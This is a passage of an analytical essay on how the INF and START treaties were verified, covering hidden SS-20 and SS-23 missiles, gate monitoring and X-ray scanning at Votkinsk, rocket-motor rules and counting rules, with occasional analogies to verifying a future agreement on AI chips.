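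Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, shared Adelman's doubt that Moscow had a motive to cheat. He wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that it could openly buy more SS-25s instead. His argument would hold even if American satellites detected nothing, but SS-25s were not a cheap substitute. Matching 300 SS-20s warhead for warhead would have taken 900 SS-25s, nearly four times the whole Soviet mobile ICBM force at the start of 1990, while hidden SS-20s were already paid for. Re-aiming some of its other long-range missiles at Europe would have been cheaper for the Soviet Union than buying SS-25s, but would have left fewer missiles for targets in the United States.

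### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23 is the hardest case for defenders of the treaty because the undeclared missiles did exist. It was a mobile missile with a much shorter range than the SS-20, but still long enough for the treaty to ban it. The Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s when it signed the treaty and 239 by the time it entered into force. In October 1989 it announced that it had met its obligation to destroy them. In March 1990, East Germany said it was destroying some combat-ready SS-23s of its own. When American officials asked about these, they learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s too.

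Local officials at first suggested there might be as many as 100 undeclared SS-23s, and later fewer than 50, according to *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee. *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (Arms Control Association, 1997) gives the number as 72, with 24 in each country. The Soviet Union had declared 239, so its declaration left out nearly a quarter of the total of 311.

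American intelligence had not suspected that these missiles were there, and Hyde thought it would have stayed "totally in the dark" if Eastern Europe had not become freer and more open. Neither satellites nor inspectors had found them. The treaty let inspectors visit only sites that its two parties had declared, and the three allies were not parties.

Whether the transfer broke the treaty depended on who owned the missiles and when they had changed hands. Each party had promised to eliminate "its" missiles. Moscow said it had handed these over before the treaty could apply to them, and the Arms Control Association dates the transfer to two years before the signing. The American government interpreted the treaty as banning any transfer after signature, because each side had to destroy all its missiles and could not produce more for any purpose. Under that interpretation, a transfer in 1985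 would have been legal, but one in early 1988 would not. Hyde doubted that the United States could establish the date from its own records, since it had not noticed the missiles at the time.

In a supplemental report to Congress in September 1991, the United States government found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably violated" the treaty's rules on elimination (quoted in Hafemeister, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The probable violation concerned only the missiles' re-entry vehicles, the sections that carry a warhead back down through the atmosphere. According to the report, the Soviet Union had failed to destroy these by the agreed procedures.

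David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was more forgiving. American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss a similar one with West Germany, which owned Pershing 1a missiles that the two countries controlled jointly. These missiles also numbered 72, according to an essay by NATO's former commander, Bernard Rogers, reprinted in the CIA file on SS-20 production.

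The two cases involved similar numbers of missiles, but everyone knew about the Pershings. The treaty required the United States to withdraw the Pershings' warheads, and West Germany had announced that it would give up the missiles. Hyde was especially angry that Soviet diplomats had complained about the Pershings while their own government was concealing the SS-23s. Moscow also said that its allies' missiles were for conventional warheads only, but the allies had the connecting sections needed to fit nuclear ones.

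The SS-23s are an awkward precedent for Nitze's argument. A combat-ready missile needs trained crews and somewhere to keep it, and American intelligence had missed both in three countries. In 1997, about twelve years after the transfer, Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten missiles each, and the Arms Control Association reported that these were believed to be operational. But 24 missiles in an allied army are easier to overlook than several hundred SS-20s in a secret Soviet force, and the 72 short-range missiles did little to change the military balance. Hyde's complaint was mainly about Soviet honesty and the quality of American intelligence.

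### What the destruction of 654 SS-20s established

By 31 May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20 missiles and 509 of their launchers, according to Senate figures that Hafemeister reproduces. So the original CIA and State Department estimate of 550 to 600 missiles was too low. The total is also four more than the 650 that Moscow declared at the signing, possibly because the Soviet Union corrected some errors in its treaty data in the summer of 1988.

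The total of 654 doesn't show whether the Soviet Union had other SS-20s. Inspectors counted the missiles that Soviet officers presented for destruction, and a country with 1,200 could also have presented 654. Inspectors arrived at the Votkinsk factory gate too late to settle the question, because they couldn't count missiles that had already left. AI chips sold before monitoring begins would raise the same problem.

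A declaration can exceed US estimates and still be incomplete. Moscow declared at least 50 more SS-20s than the CIA thought it had, which may suggest honesty. But it also declared far more SS-23s than the Pentagon had publicly estimated, and left some out. According to Hyde, the Pentagon's public estimate in 1988 was only that there were more than 75 SS-23s. The Soviet Union declared 239 and omitted another 72.

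Later evidence counts more strongly against Helms. In March 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the US government sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms control treaties. Its INF list, which Hafemeister summarises, includes two SS-12 missiles left behind at a base, some SS-20s parked just outside the sites where they were due to be destroyed, and, as a probable violation, the SS-23s. The list does not mention a hidden stock of SS-20s.

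Several hundred hidden missiles would have needed guards, drivers and storage sites, and after 1991 some of those people would have had good reasons to talk. This and the lack of evidence for hidden launchers make DIA's estimate look too high. A few dozen SS-20s in a warehouse are harder to rule out, since 72 SS-23s had gone unnoticed until East Germany disclosed its own.

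## Inspectors at the factory gate in Votkinsk

The United States could at least try to stop the Soviet Union from adding to any missiles it had hidden before 1988. On 2 July 1988, a month after the INF Treaty entered into force, Colonel Douglas Englund led 24 American inspectors to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20. The Americans had the right to watch the plant's gate day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside.

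Arms control specialists call this portal monitoring. Foreign inspectors permanently watch a factory's exits and fence but stay out of the factory. Neither country had agreed to round-the-clock inspection of an arms plant before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Joseph Harahan's official history of the inspections.

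### A plant that made both missiles

Votkinsk was a closed city of about 100,000 people, roughly 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow. Its plant had assembled three of the missiles the treaty banned (the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23), and it was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Rocket motors, canisters and other parts came from factories elsewhere, General Roland Lajoie explained in *The INF Treaty*, a 1989 talk. Lajoie headed the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the American government had set up to carry out the treaty's inspections.

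Final assembly is a convenient stage to watch because a finished missile is large and has to leave the building. A place is a chokepoint if every controlled item must pass through it and someone there can recognise and count each one. Votkinsk was a chokepoint for SS-25s, but it was one for new SS-20s only if the Soviet Union was not assembling them anywhere else.

The hard part for inspectors was telling the SS-20 and SS-25 apart. During the negotiations, Soviet officials said they would go on making a missile that was "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20. The SS-25's first stage resembled the SS-20's, its canister was about the same size and weight, and it left the plant in a similar railcar. Apart from the SS-25's extra stage, the main difference was the length of the second stage. According to Harahan in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal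 Monitoring Inspections*, this stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference while the missile was sealed in its canister in a closed railcar.

The right to monitor the gate depended on this resemblance. After the treaty's second year, if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one, both countries would lose the right until assembly resumed. With no SS-25s coming out, any missile-sized canister at the gate would have been suspicious, and satellites might have been able to detect it.

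### A railcar leaves the plant

The treaty outlined the inspectors' rights. The two governments settled the details in December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. The memorandum covers even the angle of an X-ray beam and the make of the traffic lights.

Everything leaving the plant had to use one railway line or one road, which ran side by side past the American compound. If the Soviet Union reopened a former exit, the Americans could install equipment there too.

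Suppose a railcar carrying an SS-25 is about to leave. At least 30 minutes before it reaches the gate, Soviet officials must tell the inspectors when to expect it and whether it contains a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. They must give this notice for every railcar at least 14 metres long and every lorry with a cargo section at least that long.

The railcar then comes out at no more than 10 kilometres an hour. Sensors in the ground detect it, cameras film it, and rows of infrared lights measure its outline. Anything shorter than 14 metres can leave once the inspectors have its measurements, because an assembled SS-20 would not fit inside.

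If Soviet officials declared that a longer vehicle contained no missile, they had to open it for the inspectors to look inside. If they declared that it contained one, the inspectors entered the railcar, measured the canister and then X-rayed part of the missile. A false declaration would not have helped a cheater much, because the inspectors looked inside either way.

The negotiators had expected the inspectors to weigh vehicles as well, to find those heavy enough to contain a missile. The United States decided not to install scales, and the 1989 agreement states that vehicles leaving Votkinsk "shall not be weighed". Opening every long vehicle gave the inspectors better information. Either country could bring back weighing with six months' notice, if both agreed on the scales.

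The X-ray machine was called CargoScan. Inspectors attached the railcar to a cable, which pulled it past a narrow beam at about 15 centimetres per second. They printed two copies of the image, and an inspector and a Soviet escort signed both. The railcar could then leave for its base.

If CargoScan broke down, the Americans had four hours to repair it before the railcar could leave without a scan. This rule protected the plant's delivery schedule but made verification somewhat less certain. It did not apply if Soviet actions had caused the fault, so the Soviets could not avoid a scan by sabotaging the machine.

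### How much the X-ray could show

The Americans only needed to know whether the missile was an SS-20. But the SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles, and a full X-ray would have shown American engineers how it was built. The Soviet Union therefore wanted the machine to show only enough to tell the two missiles apart.

The solution was to X-ray only the edges of the second stage. The image could cover the 307 centimetres of the stage's cylindrical section, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, but it had to leave out a strip 139 centimetres high along the middle of the missile. That left two narrow bands along the top and bottom, where an inspector could see the four points at which the ends of the motor casing began to curve inward. The inspector could tell how long the stage was from the distance between these points.

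Each dot in the image represented about 7 millimetres, so an SS-20's second stage would have appeared about 28 dots too short, easily enough to tell the two missiles apart. A cheater could have lengthened the SS-20's second stage to match, but the result would have been a new missile that had never flown.

The Soviet side had ways to enforce these limits. Its staff marked the railcar to show where the beam should go on and off, and they could shield the rest of the missile. They also placed radiation detectors on the outside of the car, which the two sides read together after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image in front of Soviet observers and start again. The Americans also had to tell the Soviet side before switching the machine on for a test.

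This worked because the inspectors were checking a length that the Soviet Union had already disclosed, so they learned nothing new about the SS-25 from a successful scan. If the only reliable difference between the two missiles had been a secret part of the guidance system, the Soviet Union would have found the same machine much harder to accept.

### Eight open canisters a year

Inspectors could also choose a missile and ask the Soviet side to open its canister, up to eight times in each treaty year. The purpose was to deter the Soviets from shipping SS-20s out of the factory in SS-25 canisters.

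Eight openings a year could deter a large swap but not a small one. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and the inspectors picked eight at random. A single disguised SS-20 would have had a 10 percent chance of being among them. The chance of opening at least one would have been about 67 percent with ten disguised SS-20s and about 99 percent with 33, enough to carry 99 warheads.

These figures assume that an inspector looking into an open canister would recognise an SS-20. Lajoie was less sure, because it was hard to see past the third stage and the 20-centimetre difference was in the second. The missing third stage would have revealed an ordinary SS-20, but Lajoie also considered that an SS-20 might be hidden inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, "a missile inside of a missile". The United States was negotiating for an instrument that inspectors could push into the canister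 to measure the second stage. CargoScan could also see through a sleeve, and it would check every missile instead of eight a year.

Lajoie conceded that a swap at Votkinsk "may not be the most likely cheating scenario", since it would have taken place at the one Soviet site where 30 Americans lived. This is a reasonable objection to spending so much effort on a swap, but the Americans' presence was part of what made one unlikely. Without them, Votkinsk would have been the easiest place to make more SS-20s, since it already had the workers, the tools and a steady traffic of similar railcars in which to hide the missiles.

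Inspectors at the gate could not detect SS-20s that were already in SS-25 canisters at a base, as the New York City Tribune had suggested some might be. To check for these, the 1989 agreement let the Americans measure the neutrons coming from a canister when they inspected a site on the treaty's list, such as an SS-20 base that the Soviet Union had converted for SS-25s. The material in nuclear warheads gives off neutrons, and the two countries expected the SS-20, with its three warheads, to produce a different pattern from the SS-25, with one.

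To establish the detector readings for an SS-25, the Americans would first measure two missiles of each type, picking each pair from nine that the Soviet side presented. They would then have one canister of each type opened to confirm that it held the right missile. In later inspections, the Soviet side would have to open a canister if any reading differed from the SS-25 figure by more than 50 percent. Even a disguised SS-20 with its warheads removed would probably have failed, because its readings would have been too low. The inspectors could also have one canister of their choice opened at each site, whatever the readings. As at the gate, they compared an object with a known example and learned little else about it.

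### Guard duty in Votkinsk and Utah

The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors at Votkinsk at a time. As many as 23 of them worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, because the Pentagon wanted to keep the new inspection agency small. Harahan lists engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical staff and chefs among them. A few officers and treaty specialists supervised the site and dealt with Soviet officials.

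The inspectors also patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter, because watching the gate was only useful if nothing could leave another way. They could check that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it, but they had to tell the Soviet side before each patrol.

The inspectors could not see what was happening in the assembly halls and had no right to search vehicles going in. They had little freedom off duty either. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, wrote that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask 24 hours in advance if they wanted to leave. Soviet officials often refused, and when they agreed, they sent an escort. Like everyone else, Sanders worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic leave the plant. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, at least half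 a dozen marriages came out of the post, mostly because the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women as linguists and the Americans had sent mainly men.

In return, the Soviet Union could station 30 inspectors outside a factory in Magna, Utah, near Salt Lake City. The United States assembled no missile that looked like a banned one, so the treaty instead let the Soviets monitor a plant that had once made parts for banned missiles. The Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II there until June 1987. It was still making other rocket motors at the site, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

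| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Banned item to look for | An assembled SS-20 | The longest stage of a Pershing II |
| Similar legal missile still in production | SS-25 | None |
| Length at which closer checks began, from December 1989 | 14 metres | 3.25 metres, if the cargo could also be at least 1.02 metres in diameter |
| How inspectors checked a declared missile or stage | Measured the canister and X-rayed part of the missile | Looked at the stage and measured it directly |
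| Weighing | No | No |

The Soviet inspectors chose not to install an X-ray machine because they could look directly at the rocket stages and measure them. They had much less reason to monitor a factory than the Americans had in Votkinsk, and the treaty gave them a post mainly so that the two sides would have equal rights.

But the Magna post did affect how the two countries treated each other's inspectors. Harahan describes Soviet and American officials constantly comparing conditions at the two sites. Each country built housing for the other's inspectors, and both groups moved in within two weeks of each other in the spring of 1989. If Soviet officials had made life difficult for the Americans in Votkinsk, they would have had to expect the same for their own inspectors in Utah. The Americans, in turn, could ask only for what they were willing to let Soviet inspectors do outside a private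 American company.

### March 1990

For the first year and a half, the inspectors at Votkinsk worked without CargoScan. Secretary of State James Baker told Congress in June 1989 that compliance with the treaty had generally been "quite good" (Los Angeles Times, 1989), but the American government did not regard the monitoring as fully operational until the X-ray machine was running. According to Justin Lifflander, an inspector at the site, opponents such as Jesse Helms were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

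The Americans installed the last part of the machine, the X-ray source, in January 1990 and declared it ready in February. Soviet officials disagreed, raising questions about how the Americans would store the data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and safety. Lifflander recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried about what a powerful X-ray would do to the missile's solid fuel and what it might reveal about the missile's design. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed letting the Americans use imaging equipment at Votkinsk, but that did not settle how the machine would work in practice.

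On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it measured and then asked to scan it. Soviet officials refused, saying they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. The two sides moved the car into a heated inspection building and waited for their governments to find a solution.

It stayed there for eight days. American inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together, and Lifflander remembered the guards putting down their rifles to throw a foam football around. Meanwhile, the Soviet Defence Ministry was fining the plant for the late delivery. Soviet officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked them, half in jest, to contribute.

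On the evening of 9 March, the plant announced that the car was leaving and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty, ordered photographs, and asked the Soviet side to open the canister. They did, and Lifflander and the other inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The car then left, and two more missile cars went out later that day after inspectors checked them by hand.

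Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days reviewing the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. Harahan writes that the changes did not reduce what CargoScan could do under the 1989 agreement. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning the missiles leaving the factory.

Lifflander remembered Washington calling the episode an "ambiguity" and not a violation, which is milder than Peterson's description at the time. According to Harahan's notes, the American arms control agency covered the episode in its 1991 report on Soviet noncompliance. Lifflander was writing 25 years later, partly to remind readers how well the two countries had once cooperated. But the two accounts agree on the main events, and neither gives any reason to think that the cars held SS-20s. Soviet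 officials trying to smuggle out banned missiles would probably not have picked a public fight over the X-ray machine, particularly when the inspectors could ask to open a canister.

More likely, the Soviet side was worried about secrets and safety, and the plant needed to deliver its missiles. The treaty gave the Americans the right to take images, but they could not do so until Soviet officials had approved the equipment and the procedures. The Soviet side could therefore delay the imaging whether or not it had anything to hide.

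The episode also showed how little the inspectors could do to stop a railcar. As unarmed guests at a Soviet plant, they could only record what happened and report it. The treaty relied on the American government to respond, which it did within days. While the governments argued, the inspectors had fairly good evidence about the first missile from its open canister, but only outside measurements of the other two.

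### What the inspectors could rule out

The inspectors could say with high confidence that no assembled SS-20 left the Votkinsk plant through its gate while they were watching. They could be most confident from the end of March 1990, when they began scanning every missile that came out, except any that left during a breakdown. For about 20 months before that, they had to rely on measuring from the outside and on looking inside at most 16 opened canisters. A few disguised SS-20s could have got past them in that period, although each one would have been a considerable risk for the Soviet Union.

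The inspectors could say less about missile parts. The treaty banned the production of SS-20 stages as well as whole missiles, but inspectors did not open vehicles shorter than 14 metres, and a second stage was less than three metres long. This gap probably mattered little, because Votkinsk received its rocket motors from other factories. A cheater who wanted to assemble SS-20s elsewhere could have sent the motors there directly and avoided the American inspectors.

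The inspectors also could not know whether the plant was still assembling SS-20s and keeping them inside. That would have been a violation, but the missiles would have had no military use until they left. The Soviet Union would have had to store them behind a fence that Americans patrolled until the 13-year inspection period ended.

The inspectors also could not say anything about SS-20s that had left Votkinsk before July 1988, or about any undeclared second assembly plant. Lajoie said his inspectors could establish "with great certitude" what was happening at the sites on the treaty's list, but could not go anywhere else. For the rest of the country, he considered national technical means "by far the more crucial capability".

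The gate inspections mainly made new SS-20s more expensive and harder to hide, because the Soviet Union would have needed an undeclared plant to build them. The United States could also put more of its intelligence effort into finding such a plant, since it no longer had to work out what was in the railcars leaving Votkinsk.

The INF Treaty did not limit SS-25s, so the Americans did not need to count the ones that went past. START did limit them, and its negotiators had followed events at Votkinsk closely. Under START, inspectors at the gate had to confirm the number and type of missiles the plant declared and check that no others left, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*.

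## Closing the ways around the monitored factory

Inspectors at Votkinsk could count every new missile only if the Soviet Union was not assembling any elsewhere. START allowed mobile ICBMs, so an extra SS-25 from a secret plant would have looked like the legal ones once it reached a base. For years the United States tried to avoid this problem by proposing to ban mobile ICBMs.

### The ban that Washington proposed and gave up

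The United States had proposed the ban largely because it could not count Soviet mobile missiles accurately, as Scowcroft (1989), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, reminded President Bush that June. It feared that the Soviet Union would hide missiles and launchers and bring them out in a crisis. American intelligence was very unsure how many road-mobile missiles the Soviets had, and even less sure about those on trains. According to a staff paper attached to the memorandum, the proposal also stemmed from a very strict verification standard, which required the United States to be able to detect virtually any cheating.

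But in April 1989 Bush had decided to build two mobile ICBMs: the MX, or Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead missile that would be moved from silos onto trains, and the Midgetman, a small missile carried by road. His administration was therefore asking Congress to fund mobile missiles while proposing that the Soviet Union join it in banning them.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney still wanted to keep the ban for now as a bargaining tool. He argued that if the United States accepted mobile missiles first, it would have no leverage left to make the Soviets accept effective verification. Congress might then refuse to pay for the American missiles, leaving the Soviet Union with the only mobile ICBMs, under a limit that nobody could check. He thought the Senate would never approve such a treaty. Scowcroft, in *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, also advised Bush to keep the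 ban until Congress had acted and verification concerns were settled.

In September Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would drop its demand as soon as Congress funded an American mobile missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* reported that the Senate had adopted Bush's plan for both missiles, but the coalition behind it in the House had collapsed. The United States never deployed either missile on trains or trucks, which left the Soviet Union with the monopoly Cheney had feared. The Senate still approved START in October 1992.

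In exchange for allowing mobile missiles, the United States wanted to settle verification first. Bush's staff recommended refusing to discuss how many mobile warheads each side could have until they had agreed how to check them. The Soviets had proposed a limit of 1,600 warheads, most figures discussed in Washington were between 500 and 1,000, and the treaty set the limit at 1,100.

The chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, later described an emerging package in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*. It included some form of permanent monitoring for all mobile ICBMs and a limit of 250 spares. The limit also covered SS-24s built for silos, which the Soviets had wanted to exclude. Otherwise they could have kept extra SS-24s for their trains by calling them silo missiles. Burt's main concession was a ban on using missiles covered by START to put weapons into space.

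### Inspectors at three plants

Article XI of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) gave each side the right to monitor the other's mobile-missile plants continuously, to confirm how many missiles they produced. In the Soviet Union, this right covered the plants at Votkinsk, which made the SS-25, and Pavlograd, Ukraine, which made the SS-24. In the United States, it covered Thiokol's plant at Promontory, Utah, which made the first stage of the MX.

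START treated the MX as a mobile missile even though it had never flown from a mobile launcher, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The United States stored and moved the MX in separate stages. For such missiles, the treaty counted the first stage as the missile, so Soviet inspectors had to watch the plant that made the first stage.

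In June 1989 the United States planned to monitor plants that made stages for long-range missiles and also made a rocket motor at least as big as the first stage of the smallest mobile missile. Some officials wanted to include every plant equipped to make a motor that size, which would have added three plants in the United States and three to six in the Soviet Union. Others thought this would cost too much and bring too many Soviet inspectors to American plants. Scowcroft's staff noted that a review might add final assembly plants. For Soviet missiles, the final treaty put permanent inspectors only at the assembly plants and set rules for where motors could be.

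### Motors and nozzles

A plant that makes large solid rocket motors is harder to disguise than a secret assembly plant, which Dewey had argued could pass for a car factory. Workers pour a thick mixture of fuel and other chemicals into the motor's casing and leave it to harden, which requires pits or chambers wide and deep enough to hold the whole motor. The estimate of at most nine more plants suggests that few places in either country had this equipment beyond those already on the American list.

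The propellant also sticks to the casing as it hardens. According to the legal analysis published by NTI, the two countries told each other that they made all their motors this way and did not use propellant cartridges made to slide into a casing. A cheater therefore needed a finished motor from a plant with the right pits, and could not send empty casings and propellant separately to a small workshop.

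START's rules covered the motor of the first stage, which is the largest. Under Article IV, a country could keep these motors only at places where it made, stored or tested them, and at the plants where it assembled mobile missiles. Each side had to list these places and could move motors between them.

The rules were stricter once a motor had a nozzle, which directs the exhaust and which the motor needs to propel a missile. A motor with its nozzle attached was allowed only at a missile plant or a test site. Under Article V, it could leave the missile plant only as part of an assembled first stage or an assembled missile.

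A Soviet factory that made a first-stage motor for an SS-25 could store it, send it to a test site or send it to Votkinsk, where workers attached the nozzle. After that, the motor could leave only inside a missile, through the gate where American inspectors were counting. If motors with nozzles could have left separately, Votkinsk could have done most of the difficult work and shipped the parts to a secret site for assembly without raising the inspectors' missile count.

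The motor rules move control from the finished missile to a part that few plants can make. An AI agreement could similarly control chip-making tools or memory. The motor rules also restore some of the advantage of a ban, because a single first-stage motor in an unlisted warehouse would have been a violation, even if nobody had built a missile around it.

These rules had a large gap, because neither article limited how many motors a country could make or required anyone to count them. The United States also had no inspectors at the gates of the Soviet factories that supplied Votkinsk with motors. If one of those factories had made 100 motors and sent 80 to Votkinsk and 20 to a secret plant, the inspectors at Votkinsk would have counted 80 missiles and had no reason to expect more. The United States would have had to find the other 20 motors on the way to the secret plant or after they arrived.

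It was also hard to tell which factories needed monitoring. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, advised the Pentagon on this question. According to a background paper in its *START Treaty* (1990), plants use identical equipment to make motors for missiles and for space rockets. So a factory that had only ever made space rockets might be able to supply a secret missile plant.

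### Why neither side could inspect anything it liked

START allowed each side to carry out suspect-site inspections to confirm that nobody was covertly assembling mobile ICBMs, or their first stages, at a given site. But Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, counts only three suspect sites on each side.

A right to inspect "anytime, anywhere" would have covered the whole country. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA how many such inspections a treaty would need. OTA thought they might help deter cheating but judged an unlimited right impractical. Inspectors could learn secrets unrelated to missiles, and most of the cost would come from preparing sites to prevent this. OTA estimated that preparing many hundreds of American sites could cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with perhaps a few hundred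 million for tens of sites. The inspection agency was spending about $40 million a year on the INF inspections.

Unlimited inspections could also have violated the Constitution, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, because many of the places Soviet inspectors might have wanted to see were private. Scowcroft's staff thought a short agreed list was consistent with that protection.

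So under the American proposal in 1989, each side would have to accept inspections at listed sites, mainly plants that made solid rocket motors. It could refuse inspections anywhere else, but would then have to make a "good faith" effort to settle the concern in some other way.

The Pentagon's civilian leadership wanted a much longer list that included major military storage sites, civilian railyards, and almost all the motor plants without permanent inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of Central Intelligence objected that this would be too intrusive. Scowcroft's staff saw no way to reconcile the two positions and advised against reopening the argument.

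The Pentagon also objected that, if the Soviets had a right of refusal, they would probably refuse inspections of any plant where they were cheating. This would matter less if a refusal were good evidence of cheating, but the United States was planning to refuse inspections too. The National Reconnaissance Office's *"Unlisted" Suspect Site Inspection Requests Under START* (1990) advised the White House that the Soviets should have to name a particular building and offer some evidence. It also advised that American officials should turn the request down if they then found that nothing illegal was going on there.

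An honest government might therefore refuse almost as often as a dishonest one. Suppose an honest government would refuse eight requests in ten and a cheater would refuse all ten. An analyst who thought there was a 20 percent chance of cheating at a site would raise that estimate to only about 24 percent after a refusal. OTA thought frequent and unjustified obstruction would be more revealing and would lead the other side to watch more closely with its satellites.

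Agreeing to an inspection might not have ended suspicion either. In its memo, the National Reconnaissance Office warned that if inspectors found nothing, critics could say "you just didn't get there fast enough this time", so it expected governments to request few inspections.

The Soviet Union also had secrets to protect. Its officials at Votkinsk had held up missile shipments in a dispute over X-raying the edges of one rocket stage, so Moscow was unlikely to welcome American inspectors at any military site Washington chose. Each government wanted more access to the other's territory than it was willing to give.

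### Whether a short list was worth having

A government that wanted to assemble missiles in secret could avoid three listed buildings. The inspections made it riskier to use certain existing sites, so a cheater would have to set up or convert another one. They were not meant to find a secret plant by searching the country.

OTA thought inspections could force a cheater to build a separate secret system, which satellites might then find. In 1989 some American officials had made a similar argument for putting permanent inspectors at only a few motor plants. They said secret production would be easiest at these plants, and that the Soviets could not be confident of hiding a move to other plants from satellites and short-notice inspections. These are good arguments, but they depend on inspectors covering the most suitable sites and on satellites being able to recognise a new site.

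Inspections of listed sites also work only if the list stays short. START allowed each side no more than 50 storage and repair sites for long-range missiles, though in September 1990 neither side had more than ten. The Federation of American Scientists explains that without some limit, a fixed number of inspections could not have given much confidence. If inspectors visited five randomly chosen sites a year and one site contained illegal missiles, their chance of visiting it that year would be 50 percent with ten sites, 10 percent with 50, and 1 percent with 500.

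The treaty's supporters were confident that the measures would work together. *Verifying START*, a 1990 article in Arms Control Today, argued that even a few hundred illegal mobile warheads would need so much secret support, such as maintenance and testing, that the United States "would surely" detect it. This argument is more convincing for SS-25s than for SS-24s, because a cheater would need only a tenth as many SS-24s to carry the same number of warheads.

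OTA found experts sharply divided over whether the Soviet Union would trust missiles from a plant whose products had never flown, with each side claiming that its own view was the consensus. Some thought that Soviet engineers could skip flight tests and fire the stages on the ground instead. The nozzle rule would have made ground tests riskier, because a realistic test requires a nozzle, and a first-stage motor with a nozzle was illegal everywhere except at a listed missile plant or test site. The Soviets would have had to test the secret plant's motors at a place the Americans already knew about, or fire them somewhere else and hope that no satellite detected the heat and smoke.

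## Rules on what counts, and when

American analysts could photograph a canister on a railway wagon or a launcher beside its garage, but they could not see whether there was a missile inside. Two governments could therefore study the same photographs and reach different totals. START dealt with this through counting rules. Paul Nitze, in the 1987 speech from the CIA file, defined these as the agreed standards for counting weapons against a treaty's limits.

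START set a limit of 250 non-deployed mobile missiles. A counting rule determines when a missile counts toward that limit, and an inspection checks how many missiles are at a particular site. A treaty with equal limits could be very unequal if its counting rules undercounted weapons held mainly by one side. Nitze thought people tended to dismiss these rules as technical details.

The argument over the SS-16s at Plesetsk had been about whether a missile in a warehouse near its launcher counted as deployed. START's rules would have counted the launcher as loaded, wherever the missile was, unless it was a test or training launcher, which had separate limits.

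### From the factory to the scrapyard

A good counting rule replaces a fact outsiders cannot see with one they can. Under Article III of the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, a new silo counts as holding a missile when workers finish digging it and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging begins, whichever is earlier. Satellites can detect the digging, so analysts do not need to know when a missile goes in. The owner gains nothing by leaving the silo unfinished.

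A mobile missile starts to count when it first leaves the plant that made it. Inspectors at Votkinsk could see this happen, but could not see workers finish a missile in the assembly hall.

A mobile launcher also starts to count when it leaves its factory. Once it reaches the maintenance facility of a missile base, it counts as holding one deployed missile. Each base may keep up to two spare launchers of each type that are exempt from this rule. The US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a deployed missile as one that a deployed launcher contains or "is considered" to contain, so the owner cannot lower its total by saying that some launchers are empty. If a crew takes a missile out for repair and keeps it at the base, the missile still counts as in its launcher, so nobody counts it twice.

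A launch canister counts as containing a missile from the time it first leaves the place where workers load it until the missile is launched or removed for destruction. According to the US government's official analysis of the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet negotiators insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The rule also made counting easier, because canisters are visible and nobody had to open one to count it.

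These rules can overcount, because an empty launcher at a base counts as much as a loaded one. An owner who wants a lower total can destroy the launcher under procedures that let the other side check, so the rules give owners a reason to provide evidence.

The canister rule had a weakness, though, because a canister holding a training model did not count, and START allowed training models at places where real missiles were illegal. Satellite images could not show which one a canister held. If the United States had spotted a canister at an undeclared site, the Soviet Union could have said that it held a training model. The US government expected the owner to prove this, perhaps by inviting inspectors, but its analysis does not describe an automatic right to look inside.

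### Warheads on paper

Under START's system of warhead attribution, each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. An SS-25 counted as one warhead and an SS-24 as ten, so an analyst who knew how many of each the Soviet Union had deployed could work out the total without seeing any warheads. The treaty uses "warhead" for this unit of account and "reentry vehicle" for the physical object on the missile. An AI agreement would need its own unit for counting chips of differing power.

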